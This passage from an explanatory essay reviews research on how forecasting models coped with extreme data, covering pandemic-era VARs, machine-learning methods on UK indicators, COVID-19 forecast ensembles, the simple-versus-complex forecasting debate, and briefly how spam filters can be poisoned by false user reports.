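The simplest response is to leave the months with outliers out of the estimation. Schorfheide and Song (2024), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, did this with a VAR they had developed before the pandemic, which uses 11 monthly and quarterly series, and deliberately changed nothing else. Their forecasts for the US economy were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but after that they were about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They conclude that excluding a few months is a promising alternative to sophisticated models of outliers.

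Lenza and Primiceri keep the months but give them less weight. They write the VAR as

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ,

where yₜ contains all the series, C and the B matrices contain the coefficients, and εₜ is a set of shocks of normal size. The factor sₜ is 1 until February 2020 and takes a separate value in each of the next three months, which the model estimates from the data. The most likely values were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing each month's data by its sₜ turns the problem back into an ordinary VAR. In a least-squares fit, April would then count for 1/70², or about one five-thousandth, of a normal month.

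Dropping a month amounts to making its sₜ infinite, and treating it as normal amounts to setting sₜ to 1. With factors of 17 to 70, the fitted coefficients were very similar to those from data that stopped in February 2020. Huber's loss also reduces the pull of extreme points, but it identifies them by their residuals, which masking can distort. Lenza and Primiceri avoid this problem because they know when the pandemic began. Their method needs such a date, so it would help little against scattered errors or secret tampering.

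In Carriero and colleagues' model, each series has a small probability every month of a burst that multiplies the standard deviation of its shocks by between 2 and 20 for that month. The researchers do not specify the dates of these bursts, and they estimate the probability of a burst separately for each series. The model also allows slower, lasting changes in volatility, and one version adds frequent smaller outliers. They found outliers long before 2020, especially in real income.

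With data up to April 2020, the version with both kinds of outlier predicted payroll growth of −20.1% for May, again at an annual rate. A model with only the lasting changes in volatility predicted −17.8%. Payrolls actually rose, but both forecasts were much closer than the standard model's −136%. All three models had the same 193 coefficients in each equation and differed only in how they described the errors. The standard model used the simplest description and made the worst forecast.

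In normal times, the standard model's simplicity did little harm to its forecasts. In Carriero and colleagues' comparison of forecasts for 1975 to 2017, its typical errors were mostly within 3% of those of the model with lasting changes in volatility. When they scored the whole range of outcomes each model predicted, the standard model was often 20 to 25% better two years ahead. Adding outliers to the volatility model improved its score at that horizon by at most 15%, so the standard model may have been the best of the three there. A forecaster choosing a model in 2019 by past performance would have had little reason to reject the standard one.

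### Good coefficients, bad ranges

Dropping the extreme months can give acceptable coefficients if the pandemic changed the size of the shocks but not how they spread through the economy, because the coefficients describe that spread and the earlier decades contain plenty of evidence about it. Carriero and colleagues found some support for this condition when they re-estimated their models month by month from January 2020 to March 2021. The coefficients of the standard model shifted, particularly for measures of economic activity, while those of the models that allowed for changing volatility mostly stayed the same. In 2020, Lenza and Primiceri considered it too early to tell whether the pandemic had changed how shocks spread.

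A forecast also needs a range, and its width depends on the size of future shocks. If a normal month's shock to unemployment has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a model that has never seen 2020 gives next month's figure a 95% range of about ±0.2 points. Lenza and Primiceri instead assume that the factor s falls back towards 1 after May 2020, with the excess shrinking by about 20% a month. Starting from 20 in May, it would be

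1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2

in June, which widens the range to ±3.2 points. A year after May it would still be 2.3. The rate of 20% is an assumption, because their data ended in May and contained no evidence about the decline.

Lenza and Primiceri tested the effect of leaving out the pandemic months by forecasting several series, assuming unemployment would follow the consensus projection and fall to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. A VAR fitted to data up to February 2020 gave broadly similar central forecasts to their own model. But its short-term forecast ranges for consumption were very narrow, and they conclude that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty".

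Carriero and colleagues also tried treating extreme values as missing. They counted a value as extreme if it was more than five interquartile ranges from the series' median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data). This removes extreme values from both the estimation and the starting point of the forecast. Dropping April only from the estimation would leave it in the starting point. If π is 0.5 and the latest value is −15, the forecast for the next month is −7.5, however carefully the forecaster estimated π.

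This method's ranges were mostly narrow, although those for unemployment were sometimes wider than the ranges from the model with outliers. To compare the models' fit, Carriero and colleagues summed the logarithms of the probability densities that each model had assigned to outcomes one month ahead. Between March 2020 and February 2021, a model with occasional large bursts scored best. The method that treated extreme values as missing gave further extremes almost no probability, and it scored about 950 points below the model with only lasting changes in volatility. Only the standard model did worse.

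The model that allowed only lasting changes in volatility made the opposite mistake. It treated the spring of 2020 as a permanent increase in the size of shocks, so its forecast ranges became even wider than the standard model's. Allowing for one-month bursts of volatility made the ranges much narrower.

Schorfheide and Song's success after the second quarter is consistent with these results. Their forecasts matched the median of a survey, which shows that the central forecasts were competitive but does not show whether the ranges around them were wide enough.

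### Nonlinear methods on UK data

All these VARs are linear. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, compared 20 linear and nonlinear methods. They used 112 monthly UK indicators and some US series to forecast 12 of the UK indicators one to three months ahead. They refitted every model each month of the test period, which ran from January 2008 to the autumn of 2020.

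Because a random forest only averages past responses, it can't predict a 10% fall in hours worked if the worst monthly fall in its training data was 3%. Boosted trees have much the same limitation in practice. Linear models, neural networks and kernel ridge regression have no such limit.

A "macroeconomic random forest" combines the two approaches. Its trees sort months by economic conditions, but each group gets its own small linear equation instead of an average. The estimated dependence of the series on its recent past can therefore vary with economic conditions, and the equation can extend that pattern to values outside the range of the data. In one version, the equation has only six predictors: two past values of the series and four summaries of the other indicators.

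The table shows each method's mean squared error over the whole test period, divided by that of an autoregression, which predicts a series using only its own past. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than this simple benchmark.

| Method | Hours worked, 1 month ahead | Hours worked, 3 months | Unemployment, 1 month | Industrial production, 1 month | Retail trade, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
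| No change | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ridge | 1.66 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Lasso | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Boosted trees | 1.41 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Macroeconomic random forest | 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.84 |

Hours worked fell and recovered on a scale not seen in the training data. Only the macroeconomic forests beat the autoregression one month ahead, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute to the forests' ability to extrapolate. But three months ahead, the same forest's error was 2.5 times the benchmark's, and it also did badly on industrial production and retail trade. For retail trade, assuming no change gave the best result in the table.

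The inability to extrapolate was sometimes an advantage because, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note, a method that can't go beyond past values also can't make an implausible forecast. UK employment barely fell in 2020 because the government intervened to protect jobs. One version of ridge, which had been among the best methods for employment before the pandemic, wrongly predicted a collapse. A version of the random forest that used moving averages of the indicators did best two and three months ahead.

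A real crisis in the training data can mislead a model, as happened with forecasts of housing costs in the retail price index. The data began in 1998 and included only one earlier recession, that of 2008–09, when economic activity and housing costs fell together. Most of the methods that used many indicators therefore predicted another fall in 2020. From 2011 to 2020, ridge's mean squared error three months ahead was 16 times that of the autoregression, and the Lasso's was 11 times. During the pandemic, only two macroeconomic forests beat the benchmark, and their linear equations used only past values of the series. Having few predictors in the equation helped here because it excluded an association based on a single event.

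These comparisons square the errors, so a few months have great influence, and the ranking of methods may depend mainly on what each one predicted for the spring of 2020. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that the pandemic part of their sample is short. They also picked the best pandemic models after seeing the results, whereas a forecaster in February 2020 could not have known which of the 20 methods to use.

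### Combining forecasts of cases and deaths

Extreme values can also reach a forecast through another model's output. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them into an ensemble that predicted reported cases and deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ensemble in its official communications. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) examined how best to combine the teams' forecasts.

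Teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or anomalies in the reported data. In February 2021, Ohio's figures contained a large spike in deaths. Within a week, the data provider had spread those deaths over earlier dates, but some models had already treated the spike as current. Example forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

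Ray and colleagues compared the mean of the teams' forecasts with the median. The two usually scored about equally well, but the mean occasionally failed badly, generally when a team submitted an extreme forecast. For most combinations of target and period, the median had the better average score and the better worst score. The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. As in the five-point example, parsimony does not explain the improvement, since neither the mean nor the median has any weights to estimate.

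The median's stated probabilities were less accurate than the mean's for cases, where most teams erred in the same direction. Forecasts of cases tended to be too low, and the median's were generally lower than the mean's.

Ray and colleagues also tested trained combinations, which give more weight to teams with a good recent record. The weight of team m was proportional to

exp(−θ × rₘ),

where rₘ measures the team's errors over the previous 12 weeks relative to a simple baseline. If two teams have values of 0.8 and 1.2 and θ is 5, the better one gets 88% of the weight and the other 12%. With θ at zero, all weights are equal. The procedure chose θ afresh each week, using whichever value would have worked best in the recent past, and included only the ten best teams.

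While Ray and colleagues were developing the methods, up to April 2021, the trained combinations beat the equally weighted ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained combinations still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

They explain the difference by how stable the teams' performance was. Cases rise before deaths do, so a good model can use them to predict changes in deaths, and a few teams forecast deaths well throughout. Cases had no comparable early signal. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave declined, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. By then, the trained combination had given that model more weight. Much the same happened with another model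 during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

The trained mean and the trained median performed similarly, which suggests that selecting teams by their record can itself keep out some extreme forecasts. This selection fails when the extreme forecast comes from a team that has recently done well. Equal weights avoid that risk, which is an advantage of a simple method when past performance is a poor guide. But they protect against extreme forecasts only when combined with the median.

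### Does complexity usually make forecasts worse?

Green and Armstrong (2015) claim a much broader advantage for simplicity. Their review, *Simple versus complex forecasting*, gathered 97 comparisons from 32 papers in business, economics, politics and other fields. In 81 of the comparisons, simple methods were about as accurate as complex ones or more accurate. In the 25 papers where the difference in error could be calculated, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

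Green and Armstrong call a forecasting process simple if its users can understand the method, how it represents earlier knowledge, how its parts fit together and how its forecasts bear on their decisions. This definition differs from the four senses of parsimony, and it explicitly excludes the number of variables as a criterion. One of the simple models in their review forecasts US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables, and its error was 48% lower than that of the typical regression model it was compared with. An assessor who wants few predictors would call that model complex. Green and Armstrong also set aside studies that readers had sent them, typically because those studies measured complexity by the number of variables.

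The advantage of simple methods shrank over the M-Competitions, a series of forecasting contests. Their errors were 34% lower than those of complex methods in the first contest (1982), 27% lower in the second (1993) and almost 1% lower in the third (2000). Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned how hard simple methods are to beat and stopped entering the complex ones that failed badly. If so, the 27% average partly reflects which complex methods people tried. Green and Armstrong call their assessment crude and do not claim that it is definitive or comprehensive.

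Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, offer counterexamples to the general preference for simple methods, although they were replying to a companion article that advised forecasters to be conservative. They reanalysed 998 monthly series from the third M-Competition. The most accurate method overall was a fairly simple one that removes seasonal patterns and lets trends fade out. ARIMA, a more elaborate family of models from which software selects one for each series, came second in almost every group. On series where the ranking of methods was stable over time, ARIMA did about 35% better than simpler methods such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent values. They also cite a 2011 tourism forecasting competition in which ARIMA performed particularly well.

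In their other example, they predicted US petrol prices from past values of four variables, including the price of crude oil, and compared a regression with a model that gave all four standardised variables equal weight. With only 24 months of training data, the equal-weight model did marginally better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse beyond that. With more data, the regression was better overall. As with combining COVID-19 forecasts, estimating weights is worthwhile only when the data contain enough stable evidence about them.

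None of this directly measures resistance to bad data. Green and Armstrong compare accuracy on whatever data each study used, and few of the comparisons involve an extreme event. They suggest that simple methods suit unusual events, citing a study of two new government programmes in which asking experts to discuss similar past cases reduced errors by up to 54%. But that study compared the method with unaided judgement, not with a complex model.

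### Tampering with deployed filters

Anyone can refit a model to the economic data of 2020, but records of tampering are much harder to obtain, because a company whose spam filter is attacked has good reason to keep both the filter and the tampered data secret.

Google has described attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter. Spammers who control many accounts can poison a filter that learns from users' reports by reporting their own messages as legitimate. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards instead used evasion against a lender's deployed model. These cases confirm that people attack working systems, but each involves a single system, so neither shows whether a simpler one would have been harmed less.

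To compare filters fairly, researchers would have to train a simple one and a complex one on the same tampered reports and test both on messages with reliable labels. They would also need to know which reports were false, so they could train clean copies of both filters and measure how much accuracy each had lost. Counting successful attacks across companies would not replace this test, because spammers prefer services with many users, and those services can also afford the most elaborate filters. Complex filters might therefore suffer more successful attacks even if they resisted each attempt better.

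Forecasts through the pandemic can't replace such a test either, because every forecasting model received the same data, while a spammer can tailor false reports to the filter in use.
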